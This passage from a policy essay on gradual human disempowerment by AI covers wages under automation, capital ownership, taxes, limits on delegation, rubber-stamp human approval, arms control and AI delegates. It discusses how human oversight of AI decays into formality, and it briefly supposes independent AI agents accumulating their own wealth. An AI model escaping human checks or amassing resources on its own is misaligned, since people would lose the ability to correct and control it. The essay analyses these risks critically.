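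Like a cheating rate, this success rate doesn't measure how much of the work people have handed over. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports a figure that comes closer. OpenAI says its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do, so by its estimate agents do three-quarters of the total.

Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. If so, people can hand over most of the work and keep the most important decisions. Outsiders would learn more if OpenAI also published how often its researchers reject the agents' recommendations and how often they check the results without AI.

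*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) studied more than twenty companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Workers who used generative AI were moving from doing tasks to supervising them. Some customer service staff, for example, now watch a bot talk to the customer. Supervision can be skilled, well-paid work, as in a nuclear power station, or it can mean checking a machine's output all day for low pay.

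The project found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required, and companies used the technology in very different ways. This counts against the idea that competition already leaves employers no choice. But its interviews took place between 2023 and 2025, when agents were much less capable, and most of the companies were still experimenting.

Companies commonly fed AI the past work of their specialists and asked it to predict what those specialists would say about a new project. This saves meetings, but it can reduce the specialists' influence, because a steel buyer who has just learned that a supplier is close to bankruptcy may never get the chance to mention it. Renascence's *AI Task Delegation* (2026) describes a survey by the research group Epoch AI in which 20 per cent of employed Americans delegated at least one task to AI instead of a colleague, usually with little or no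 editing of the result. The survey can't show whether the colleagues lost influence or just had fewer interruptions.

### Telling help from displacement

Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence as an open research question. Measuring productivity doesn't help, because both can raise it. A better way is to observe what happens when the AI is wrong or people want something else.

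MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), a summary of the same research, suggests that employers could slip random errors into workers' tasks to test their vigilance. It also mentions early evidence that people can complete a task with AI without retaining any knowledge of it. An employer could find out whether this was happening by repeating the test every year.

Suppose the appliance maker puts ten serious errors into draft plans each year and removes them before anyone acts on the plans. If the directors catch nine in both the first and fifth years, the system is probably helping them, however much of the work it does. If the number later falls to two, they are losing the ability to judge the plans, even if profits have risen every year.

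The directors also need to be able to act on their judgement. Past decisions to overrule the system are a biased guide to what overruling it costs, because directors will mostly have done so when it was cheap. The firm could instead estimate the cost by picking decisions at random and paying an outside team to work out the best alternative to each. The board has a real choice if keeping a plant open would cost 1 per cent of profits, but very little if it would cost 40 per cent. The outside team must not depend on the same AI, and such a team gets harder to find as fewer people know how to do the work.

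A board could do well on both tests while the forty former buyers had no influence at all. To measure the buyers' influence, researchers would need to look at cases where voters or workers wanted something that companies didn't, and record how often the companies changed what they did. Formal compliance wouldn't be enough to show influence. If a law requires a human buyer for every steel order, and firms hire people to approve the orders unread, the employment figures will improve without anyone gaining a say over what the firms buy.

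## Whether ownership, taxes and transfers keep people in charge

The forty former buyers no longer earn wages from the appliance maker, but they could still get a share of what its machines produce. They might own part of the firm, or the government might tax it and send them the money. If this worked for everyone, people could stop working and still run the economy.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages but argues that somebody must still receive the income from production. If AI systems earn nothing, all of it goes to owners of capital, who are people, and AI can invest it well for them. If AI systems do earn wages, he expects competition to keep them low, because companies can quickly build more computers and run more AI workers. If those wages stay high anyway, governments can tax them at more than 50 per cent and give the proceeds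 to people.

Davidson adds that only a small fraction of people will own much capital, so he expects economic power to become far more concentrated. The poorer half of American households own about 2.5 per cent of the country's household wealth.

### Wages under full automation

Economists disagree about what would happen to wages. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Walking over rough ground, for example, needs far more than adding up a spreadsheet. Over time, machines can do more of these tasks.

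At first, automation raises wages because the economy becomes more productive and people are still scarce. Later, displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, and wages fall unless firms build new machines fast enough to make people scarce again. If enough tasks always remain too hard for machines, wages can rise forever. But if human abilities have a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse.

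Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five. The economy grows up to ten times as fast as it otherwise would, but wages collapse as automation nears completion. In another simulation, AI quickly automates office work but many harder tasks remain. Wages fall sharply, then recover once investment catches up. So even if wages fell steeply, we couldn't tell from that alone whether the loss was permanent.

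Pay can collapse without falling to zero. The appliance maker spends $200,000 a year on agents that do the work of forty buyers, or $5,000 per buyer replaced. It would have no reason to pay a person more than that for the same work.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) finds a similar cap on wages but is more optimistic about their level. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, so machines eventually do every type of it, sometimes alongside people. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only if they charge less than the computing power to replace them would cost. Restrepo concludes that average wages would end up higher than before this kind of AI.

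Workers' share of the economy would still fall towards zero. If $H$ is the computing power needed to do all the work people do, and $Q$ is the computing power the economy has, then

$$\text{labour's share of GDP} \le \frac{H}{Q+H}.$$

Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about $10^{21}$ operations per second and a human brain's at $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$. For eight billion people, the lower figure gives an $H$ of $8\times10^{25}$. Computing capacity would therefore have to grow about 80,000-fold before the formula capped labour's share at half. A further hundredfold increase would lower the cap to 1 per cent.

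That could take decades, and the brain is only a rough guide to how much computing power a job requires. But even if Restrepo is right about wages, workers could be richer than today and still have almost no bargaining power, because a strike by everyone in the country would hardly affect output.

### A growing fortune and a shrinking share

People who own capital might do better. Suppose a former buyer has savings that grow 10 per cent a year in an economy that grows 30 per cent, and that total wealth grows as fast as the economy. If she spends none of the returns, her share of total wealth after $n$ years, relative to what it was at the start, is

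$$\left(\frac{1.10}{1.30}\right)^n.$$

After ten years she is about 2.6 times richer but has only 19 per cent of her original share. After twenty years she is 6.7 times richer and has 3.5 per cent of it, but her bank statements show only the growth in her wealth, so they give her no reason to worry.

Her savings might grow this slowly because she owns the wrong assets. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares people in an AI economy to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital, controlled politics, and were well placed to make the huge investments that industry needed. Yet within one or two centuries they had lost most of their influence.

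Millidge thinks landowners lost out partly because the valuable kinds of capital changed. A landowner knew what a field would yield and could set the rent to take nearly all of a farmer's surplus. But he couldn't judge what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain.

Millidge objects to the usual answer, buying a little of everything through an index fund, because index funds mostly hold established companies, while much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new ones. Anthropic's shares, for example, began trading publicly on 19 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), but private investors had already valued the company at $965 billion in May. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that the company set aside up to 20 per cent of the offering for ordinary investors. They can now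 share in any future growth, but they missed the growth that made Anthropic one of the world's most valuable companies.

Small losses also compound. If existing owners lose 1 per cent of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they have about half left after 69 rounds. Millidge suspects that they keep less than half of their share in each round, which would leave them with at most about 6 per cent after four.

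*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a blog post about inequality after advanced AI, describes the opposite prediction, that if everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone will earn the same return and shares of wealth will stay as they are today. The former buyer's savings would then grow at 30 per cent like everyone else's, while a neighbour with no savings would still have none.

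Even if Millidge is right that an owner's share of capital can shrink, someone else must own the share she lost. Aristocrats lost share to industrialists, who were also people. For humanity as a whole to lose its share, AI systems would have to own capital themselves or control it in practice. Millidge imagines independent AI agents that build up their own wealth, but he concedes that companies have little economic incentive to create them when obedient systems are more useful. He expects them to arise through mistakes, malice or a gradual shift towards autonomy.

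Davidson sees no reason why competition would require AI to own anything, since a person can let her AI make money unsupervised and still own the money. One reader of Millidge's post similarly compares having reliably aligned AI to being a landowner who has a tenth of the country's capital and also a tenth of its industrialists and workers devoted to making him richer. Under those conditions, the reader suggests, the aristocrats might never have declined.

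The historical comparison is also disputed. Another reader notes that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and others answer that most landowning families dropped out of the class. Some aristocrats adapted, including the Duke of Bridgewater, who made a fortune from a canal that carried coal from his mines to Manchester. The comparison is good evidence that a ruling class can lose its position while owning nearly everything, but weaker evidence that all people could lose theirs to machines.

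### Owning a company without directing it

Owners can also lose influence over a company while keeping their shares. Millidge notes that managers know far more about a company than its investors do. Someone who owns a small part of five hundred companies has little reason to study any of them, so investors mostly just prevent the worst abuses. He expects this gap in knowledge to widen when AI systems run companies faster than people can follow.

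Anthropic's corporate rules separate ownership from control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the share classes in the company's October 2026 filing. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) adds details from the final prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | At most 49.9% of the general vote |
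| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |

The general vote elects the other three directors. Someone who bought every Class A share still couldn't elect a director against the founders' wishes. The founders lose their majority only in unusual cases. If most of them can't agree, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and their share expires once fewer than three founders have been left at the company for 90 days.

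Amazon and Google together own 28 per cent of Anthropic but have no general vote. However, Zinner explains that suppliers with shares also have contracts governing when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. He cautions that this doesn't show they have used those contracts to pressure Anthropic. Still, unlike a retiree with ten shares, the suppliers have chips and data centres that Anthropic needs.

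People do control Anthropic, so this is power concentration rather than a loss of all human influence. The structure may even have benefits, since shareholders who want faster profits can push a company to drop its safety checks. But it also shows that people can have a claim on a company's profits without having a say in what it does. Claassen (2021) argues in *Property and Political Power* that property gives its owner political power only if she can decide how to invest it. Someone whose pension fund owns Anthropic shares gets some income from AI but has almost none of that power.

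### Taxing AI

For people who own little, the money would have to come from taxes. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. AI companies often charge by the token. With a 10 per cent tax, a company that bills a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents.

The tax would apply where the customer is, so an AI company couldn't avoid it by moving its data centres to a tax haven. Countries without AI companies of their own would also collect the tax. Only AI companies with revenue above a certain level would pay it.

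Tax authorities can't easily count tokens themselves, so the proposal gives this job to the cloud companies that run the models. They would try up to three methods:

1. They compare the AI company's reported token count with their own records.
2. If they can't verify the count, they charge a standard amount for that type of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil.
3. If that fails too, auditors inspect how the model generates its text.

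An AI company could cheat on the tax by counting the same text differently, secretly substituting a cheaper model, or hiding some of the model's reasoning. Irwin, Wu and Barez acknowledge that the first two auditing methods don't work yet, so today's auditors would need the third, which is intrusive. A firm could also avoid the tax by running a free model on its own computers, where there is no bill to tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such firms, but nobody has shown that one would work.

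Powerful countries might also object. When European governments taxed digital services, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin, Wu and Barez think a coalition such as the EU could resist this pressure better than one country could.

The larger problem is that the tax exempts AI that businesses use to make other things, so the appliance maker would pay nothing on its purchasing agents, while a pensioner would pay the tax on her chatbot. The tax therefore does almost nothing to make firms keep their human staff. Economists have a good reason for the exemption, since taxing the tools of production discourages investment and governments can tax the finished appliance instead.

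Taxing business use wouldn't raise much either. The forty buyers cost the appliance maker $4 million a year. If $1.2 million of that went to the government in taxes, a 10 per cent tax on the $200,000 the firm spends on agents would replace only $20,000 of it. Replacing all of it would take a 600 per cent tax. The firm's savings have gone into profits or cheaper toasters, so broad taxes on profits and consumption would probably raise far more than a tax on tokens.

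A tax protects people's incomes only if the government spends the money on them. The revenue could even reduce their influence, as oil money may have done in some rentier states. Irwin, Wu and Barez recognise this danger and want governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

### Cash payments

The simplest way to spend tax revenue is to pay everyone a regular income. This protects people's living standards and some of their influence as customers, but it doesn't give them a say over how companies produce what they buy.

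David Duvenaud worries about the politics of such payments. In his interview with Wiblin, he compares people sharing a fixed budget to baby birds, because food for one means less for the others. Today, a neighbour who starts a business usually doesn't make you poorer. If everyone lives on the same budget, you have a reason to argue that her way of life deserves less support than yours, and the government has to choose between you. He accepts that people could campaign together for a larger budget, so they wouldn't always be rivals.

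Payments that grow every year may still buy less of whatever machines also want. Suppose payments rise 10 per cent a year while the price of land rises 30 per cent. After ten years, they buy only 19 per cent as much land as they did at first. The former buyer might have wonderful medical care but no longer be able to afford a house. Duvenaud expects a long, comfortable period before the machine economy runs short of something basic like land or power, but such a shortage could eventually make people's relative disempowerment absolute.

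### Giving citizens capital

Governments could give people capital instead, usually by buying shares through a public fund. Norway's oil fund owns shares in thousands of companies and votes at their meetings. A fund like this can protect people's income and influence as long as its shares carry votes and citizens control the people who cast them.

Neither condition is met automatically. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. At the $83 offer price they are worth about $70 billion, which could pay for a great deal. But they are Class N shares, so they give the public no additional say over the company. A national fund that bought Class A shares could still be outvoted by the founders' 50.1 per cent.

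The state could also give shares directly to individuals, who would then depend less on whoever runs the fund. From 1992, Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also take away most of the discretion that, according to Claassen, gives property its political power.

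### Depending on a state that no longer needs you

All these remedies depend on the state. Critics object that they only move the problem to the government, because people who have lost their economic leverage need it to keep paying them just as it stops needing their work and taxes. Duvenaud also doubts that a small group of owners would necessarily keep their property rights if they produced nothing and made no decisions.

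Davidson has asked why this would be new, since wages and savings already depend on the state to enforce contracts and stop theft. One answer is that work limits the damage. If the state seizes a steel buyer's savings while she has a job, she can still pay next month's rent from her wages. If she lives entirely on dividends, she loses her income along with her savings.

Constitutional protection might help, but it has to cover the payments people receive as well as the fund behind them. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. The state's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. Alaskans still had their votes and jobs when the governor cut the 2016 dividend by about half after oil revenue fell. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year.

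A stronger version would make each citizen the legal owner of shares and protect that right in the constitution. The state would then have to take property from named people, which is harder than cutting a budget, but governments have done it. In 2008, Argentina took over workers' private pension accounts and moved them into the public pension system. Courts can block such a move only if officials and police obey them, and AI may eventually do those jobs too.

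Safeguards can still be useful despite these cases. Alaska still pays a dividend every year, partly because any politician who tried to abolish it would face hundreds of thousands of angry recipients. A right that everyone uses can gain defenders, so it makes sense to create one while people still have the leverage to defend it. The burden-shifting objection is strongest against a plan to wait until people have lost their jobs and then rely on the state's generosity.

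Competition could limit how people used even secure voting shares. Suppose the forty former buyers own most of the appliance maker and vote to keep the plant open. The company's costs rise, orders go to the rival, and the owners face the same choice that defeated the board. A public fund that controlled both firms could do better. It would gain nothing when one took orders from the other, so it could require both to keep their human checks. It would have no such power over a third firm, based abroad, whose owners wanted the orders.

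## Limits on delegation, and agreements that let competitors keep them

A public fund can make only the firms it owns keep their human checks, but a legislature can require this of every firm in its territory, whatever the owners want. Some existing laws require a person to approve certain decisions, some bar AI from an area of work, and some prevent AI systems from holding legal rights.

### Laws that keep decisions with people

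Since 2018, the European Union's data protection law has given people a right to avoid decisions made by a machine alone that have serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions, for example when the person explicitly consents, but the firm must then let her contest the result and have a human review it.

A lender might try to escape this rule by having a clerk sign whatever the computer recommends. In 2023 the EU's highest court made that harder, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score.

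Since January 2025, California health insurers may use AI to handle claims, but only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. The EU's AI Act will require that the people overseeing high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, be able to override and stop them. This requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it.

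Company law has had a similar rule for much longer. Every director of a Delaware corporation must be a human being, and a British company must have at least one human director. The appliance maker obeyed this rule the whole time its board was losing control.

Other laws ban certain uses of AI. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in 2025, though therapists may still use it for office work. Since February 2025 the EU has banned systems that use profiling alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime. That ban would probably cover the arrest-predicting algorithm in Critch and Russell's story, at least when the police used it. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) would go much further in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, favouring tool-like AI over AI agents in general. This would limit delegation directly, because a tool acts only when someone uses it.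 However, a programmer can turn many tools into agents with a short script that feeds each output back in as the next instruction.

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI from owning property or serving as a company officer. Such laws block AI systems from building up their own fortunes, but people may find ways around them. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that somebody could set up an American limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions, and leave it with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. Such laws also don't stop an owner from doing whatever her AI system recommends.

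### When approval becomes a signature

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an algorithm. A doctor signed every refusal, but they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine tests and didn't deny anyone care.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain why this is likely to become more common. They compare what it costs to have AI do a task with what it costs to have a person check the result. The first cost falls as computing gets cheaper. The second falls much more slowly, because people can't read or learn much faster than they do now. In a simple version of their model, the cost of checking is

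$$c_H = \frac{w \times t}{S},$$

where $w$ is the checker's wage, $t$ is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right, and $S$ is the checker's experience. A bilingual editor can check a translated sentence in seconds, but a company may need years to find out whether its strategy was sound. More experience lowers the cost only if wages don't rise even faster.

A firm will pay for a check only if the check is worth more to the firm than it costs. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect a growing amount of work that AI can do cheaply and nobody can afford to check.

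The appliance maker's purchasing agent places 3,000 orders a day. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the firm would need about 63 buyers to check them all, at a cost of $6.3 million a year, compared with the $4 million it used to pay 40 buyers to do the purchasing themselves. If the law only requires a human signature, the firm can give the job to one person, who will have less than ten seconds for each order.

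The firm could instead have her check a sample, as Catalini and colleagues expect most firms to do. She can check 30 orders properly in five hours. If one order in a hundred is faulty, she has a 26 per cent chance of finding a faulty one on a given day, and a 95 per cent chance within ten days. But if the agent places a single order that could ruin the firm, she has only a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. Sampling can therefore work well for thousands of similar decisions, but it is no use for a one-off decision such as closing a factory.

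Having a second AI check the first catches more faults only if the two have different blind spots. If each misses one fault in a hundred and their mistakes are unrelated, only one fault in 10,000 gets past both. If they miss the same faults, one in a hundred still gets through, and the firm may not know which case it is in. Catalini and colleagues call the result false confidence.

They also expect skilled human checkers to become scarcer, partly because experts who correct an AI produce the data that trains their replacement. They propose that checkers practise in simulations, as pilots do for engine failures. Their paper is a theoretical model and doesn't measure how fast any of this is happening. The Cigna case does show that human approval can become a formality even with fairly simple software.

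### Making firms pay for unchecked work

Catalini and colleagues consider slowing automation "a futile goal". They would rather make firms pay for the damage that unchecked AI does, through strict liability and compulsory insurance. Firms would also have to keep records that let outsiders reconstruct what an agent did, because insurers need that information to price the risk.

At the appliance maker, a ten-minute check costs about $8. Suppose an unchecked order has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $200,000 of damage, perhaps because the steel is brittle and ovens fail in people's kitchens. The expected damage is $20. If customers bear three-quarters of it, the firm expects to lose only $5, which is less than the check costs, so it skips the check. If the firm has to pay for all the damage, it does better to check.

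This is better than requiring a signature because it gives the firm a reason to want the check done well. But if the agent becomes a hundred times more reliable, the expected damage falls to 20 cents and the firm will stop checking, even under full liability. There may be less damage to people's kitchens, but liability keeps human checkers employed only while AI makes expensive mistakes.

Liability also requires a harm that somebody can sue over. A customer can sue over a burnt kitchen, but the directors can't sue over no longer knowing enough to overrule a system that is usually right. Catalini and colleagues accept that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest harms, which spread through a whole economy.

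### Rules that stop at a border

Kulveit and colleagues propose required oversight, areas closed to AI and limits on AI ownership, but expect such measures to "serve mostly as stopgaps". The more value is lost to a limit, the more a firm gains by evading it. Countries with strict limits may also fall behind those without them, as in Critch's story.

Britain inherited the European rule on automated decisions and relaxed it in 2025, in a law that the government promoted partly as a way to boost growth. This is the kind of step at issue here, though one case doesn't show that every country will do the same.

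How much business a country loses depends on which decisions it restricts. Steel buying can easily move abroad, but a country that insists on human judges won't lose its criminal trials to a neighbour with faster AI. The same is true of most schools and hospital wards. Limits on services like these may last longer than "stopgap" suggests, although a government could still come under pressure to relax them to save money.

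A government can apply its limits on delegation to imports by making compliance a condition of sale in its market. The EU's AI Act already covers some foreign companies if people use their systems' output inside the EU. Limits on delegation are much harder to enforce for appliances, because a customs officer can test whether a toaster is safe but can't tell by testing it whether a person decided to make it.

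### What an agreement between competitors needs

Competitors could also agree to keep the same limits. Without a way to enforce the agreement, each would gain by breaking it, just as the appliance maker and its rival would each gain by dropping their check-ins.

As with the monitors in Mohseni's model, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating. If cheating is worth $10 million and inspectors catch 40 per cent of cheats, the penalty has to be more than $25 million. If they catch only 5 per cent, it has to be more than $200 million, which the firm could be unable to pay.

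So compliance has to be easy to observe, but human judgement is hard to observe. An inspector can count signatures but can't tell whether the people who signed had thought about the decision. An agreement would work better if it specified things an outsider could measure, such as how many trained buyers a firm employs or how many planted errors they catch.

An agreement is also more likely to hold if it has few parties. If each party has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its word, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is 90 per cent for two parties, 60 per cent for ten and below 1 per cent for a hundred. An agreement can survive some cheating, but not if the cheaters take everyone else's customers.

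Limiting the development of AI is easier than limiting its use, because only a few companies can train the most advanced models, while millions of firms can let an AI agent do their purchasing. But even the developers don't think they can slow down one at a time. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories want the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

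Competition law is a further obstacle for firms. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected this defence because the law assumes that competition is good for the public. If the appliance maker and its rival agreed to keep their slower human checks, they might make a similar argument and lose.

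European law leaves more room for such agreements. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, because the savings for customers and the environment outweighed the loss of competition. But regulators have reason to be suspicious. In 2011 the Commission fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever €315 million for a washing-powder cartel that grew out of talks about an environmental scheme.

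Governments can avoid the problem by imposing the limit themselves. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes the American government could already require the country's AI companies to slow down, with little preparation. In September 2026 the government chose a voluntary approach instead. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord as "police yourselves". Embarrassment is not enough to deter a company that would gain a lot by breaking a voluntary promise.

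Binding rules could also favor the largest companies if those companies help to write them. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, reports that 26 state attorneys general want Congress to pass AI safety laws that don't shield the leading companies from competition. Smaller firms may struggle to pay for compliance, so a limit meant to preserve human influence could leave more of it with a few people.

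### Military AI

No court can fine a great power for breaking a treaty, so each side needs its own way to check whether the other is complying. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors did this with nuclear missiles. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

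Nobody has an equivalent for AI. A drone that waits for a person's permission to fire may be physically identical to one that doesn't, and an army could convert one into the other with a software update after the inspectors left. A country that let inspectors read its software might also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem to biological weapons. States banned these in 1972 but have never agreed on a formal inspection system, partly because the same laboratories can make vaccines and weapons. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify. As a partial answer, they suggest monitoring the computing power that armed forces use for AI, though they say researchers still need to test how closely computing power tracks the danger.

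They also argue that a country may want its enemies to keep humans in charge. In September 1983 a Soviet computer system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm and didn't report an attack. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. The United States was safer because a Soviet officer had the authority and the nerve to doubt the computer. An officer who had to follow the computer would not have, even if his approval was required, protected the United States in this way.

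Some limits are easier to keep because rivals share an interest in keeping them. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can verify that the other is complying, but they don't have much to gain from letting a computer start a nuclear war. Countries would be far more tempted to break a similar agreement on drones, because a drone that fires without waiting for permission may win a battle.

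Such agreements are also politically difficult. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, as saying that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president refused to cooperate with China on safety despite progress at a summit with its leader, Xi Jinping. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. It may prevent a misunderstanding, but it doesn't limit what either side delegates.

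### Slowing development to buy time

If people can't agree on limits yet, slower AI progress would give them longer to try. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the related argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

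The AI Futures Project estimates that this will delay dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is on hold.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay that automation by about four weeks if kept up throughout. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day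 wait by 37 days. They point out that researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Five months is a short time for the work societies would need to do. The EU took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. Lifland wants a slowdown of many years, mainly because he doubts that developers will soon know how to align superintelligent AI. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

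Even a long halt might do little about displacement by the AI that already exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes to halt dangerous advances while people keep access to current, safe applications. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would have an international body authorise AI development, and would treat unauthorised work beyond set limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors therefore wouldn't have to prove what the developers intended, which should make the treaty easier to enforce. But the appliance maker could go on replacing its staff with agents already on sale.

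A delay also doesn't change what firms gain by delegating. When it ends, customers will find the rival's prices just as attractive. The extra time is useful only if people use it, while they still have leverage, to do something that lasts, such as passing laws or working out how to verify a treaty.

### When people are the worse judges

Limits on delegation can also do harm. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares letting them make big decisions to letting a ten-year-old make them. He thinks aligned AI could give people more effective control over their future, because it would be better at getting them what they want. He objects to limits that would still keep AI from replacing people once there is strong evidence that it is deeply aligned.

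If an AI misdiagnosed 200 of 10,000 patients and doctors misdiagnosed 500, a law that left every diagnosis to doctors would cause 300 extra mistakes. Requiring a doctor to approve each of the AI's diagnoses could also add mistakes. If doctors overruled the AI 300 times and were right in only 100 of those cases, they would correct 100 mistakes and add 200, raising the total from 200 to 300. Patients would have good reason to resent a rule that added mistakes to protect human influence.

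Davidson's argument is strong for decisions like these, where people agree on the aim and can count the mistakes. It gives much less reason to let AI choose the aims. A machine can have a better record at diagnosing cancer, but no similar record shows whether a town should spend its money on a hospital or a park. An aligned AI might predict what the residents would choose after long reflection, but the residents can ask for that prediction and then vote.

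His argument also depends on evidence of alignment that nobody has yet. Until somebody has it, it makes sense to avoid handovers that people couldn't reverse. A hospital can let AI make the diagnoses and still employ enough doctors to take over if something goes wrong. If the AI turns out to be trustworthy, the hospital will have wasted some money on salaries, but its patients will still have received better diagnoses.

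Those doctors will need practice. Letting them decide 5 per cent of cases alone would cause about 15 extra mistakes in 10,000 cases, which they could avoid by practising on simulated patients instead. Sahoo proposes reserving some important government decisions for human deliberation, even if this is less efficient, so that officials stay in practice too. Simulation would probably work less well for politics, since people may not argue seriously over an imaginary budget.

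The objection is weakest against bans on AI ownership. Davidson says AI doesn't need to own property to manage it well, so people give up little by keeping ownership themselves. By Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, firms should then also have less incentive to evade the ban. But a ban wouldn't have helped the appliance maker's board, which lost control of the firm even though people owned it throughout.

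A requirement to keep enough staff to take over would have helped the board more. Keeping ten of the forty buyers would cost about $1 million a year, far less than checking every order. But unless the rival also kept ten of its buyers, it could use the savings to cut its prices again.

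## AI systems that represent people and protect their institutions

If a law made every appliance maker keep ten buyers, the rival could not profit by dismissing its own. The forty former buyers could campaign for such a law, but they would have to follow hearings, read drafts and answer consultations themselves, while the companies on the other side pay staff to do this. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and keep pace with automated institutions. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the political scientist Andrew Hall, who imagines "a tireless, automated delegate" for everyone. A buyer's delegate might watch the legislature, negotiate with her bank or suggest how she should vote.

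### How a delegate works

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, describe a public website they built where AI agents debate on behalf of their users. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 debates. A delegate there works in five steps:

1. It interviews its user and keeps notes on her views, which it uses in every later debate.
2. At intervals she chooses, it looks through the open debates and joins those where its notes seem good enough to represent her.
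3. It writes an opinion for her, and may also propose a statement for the whole group to adopt.
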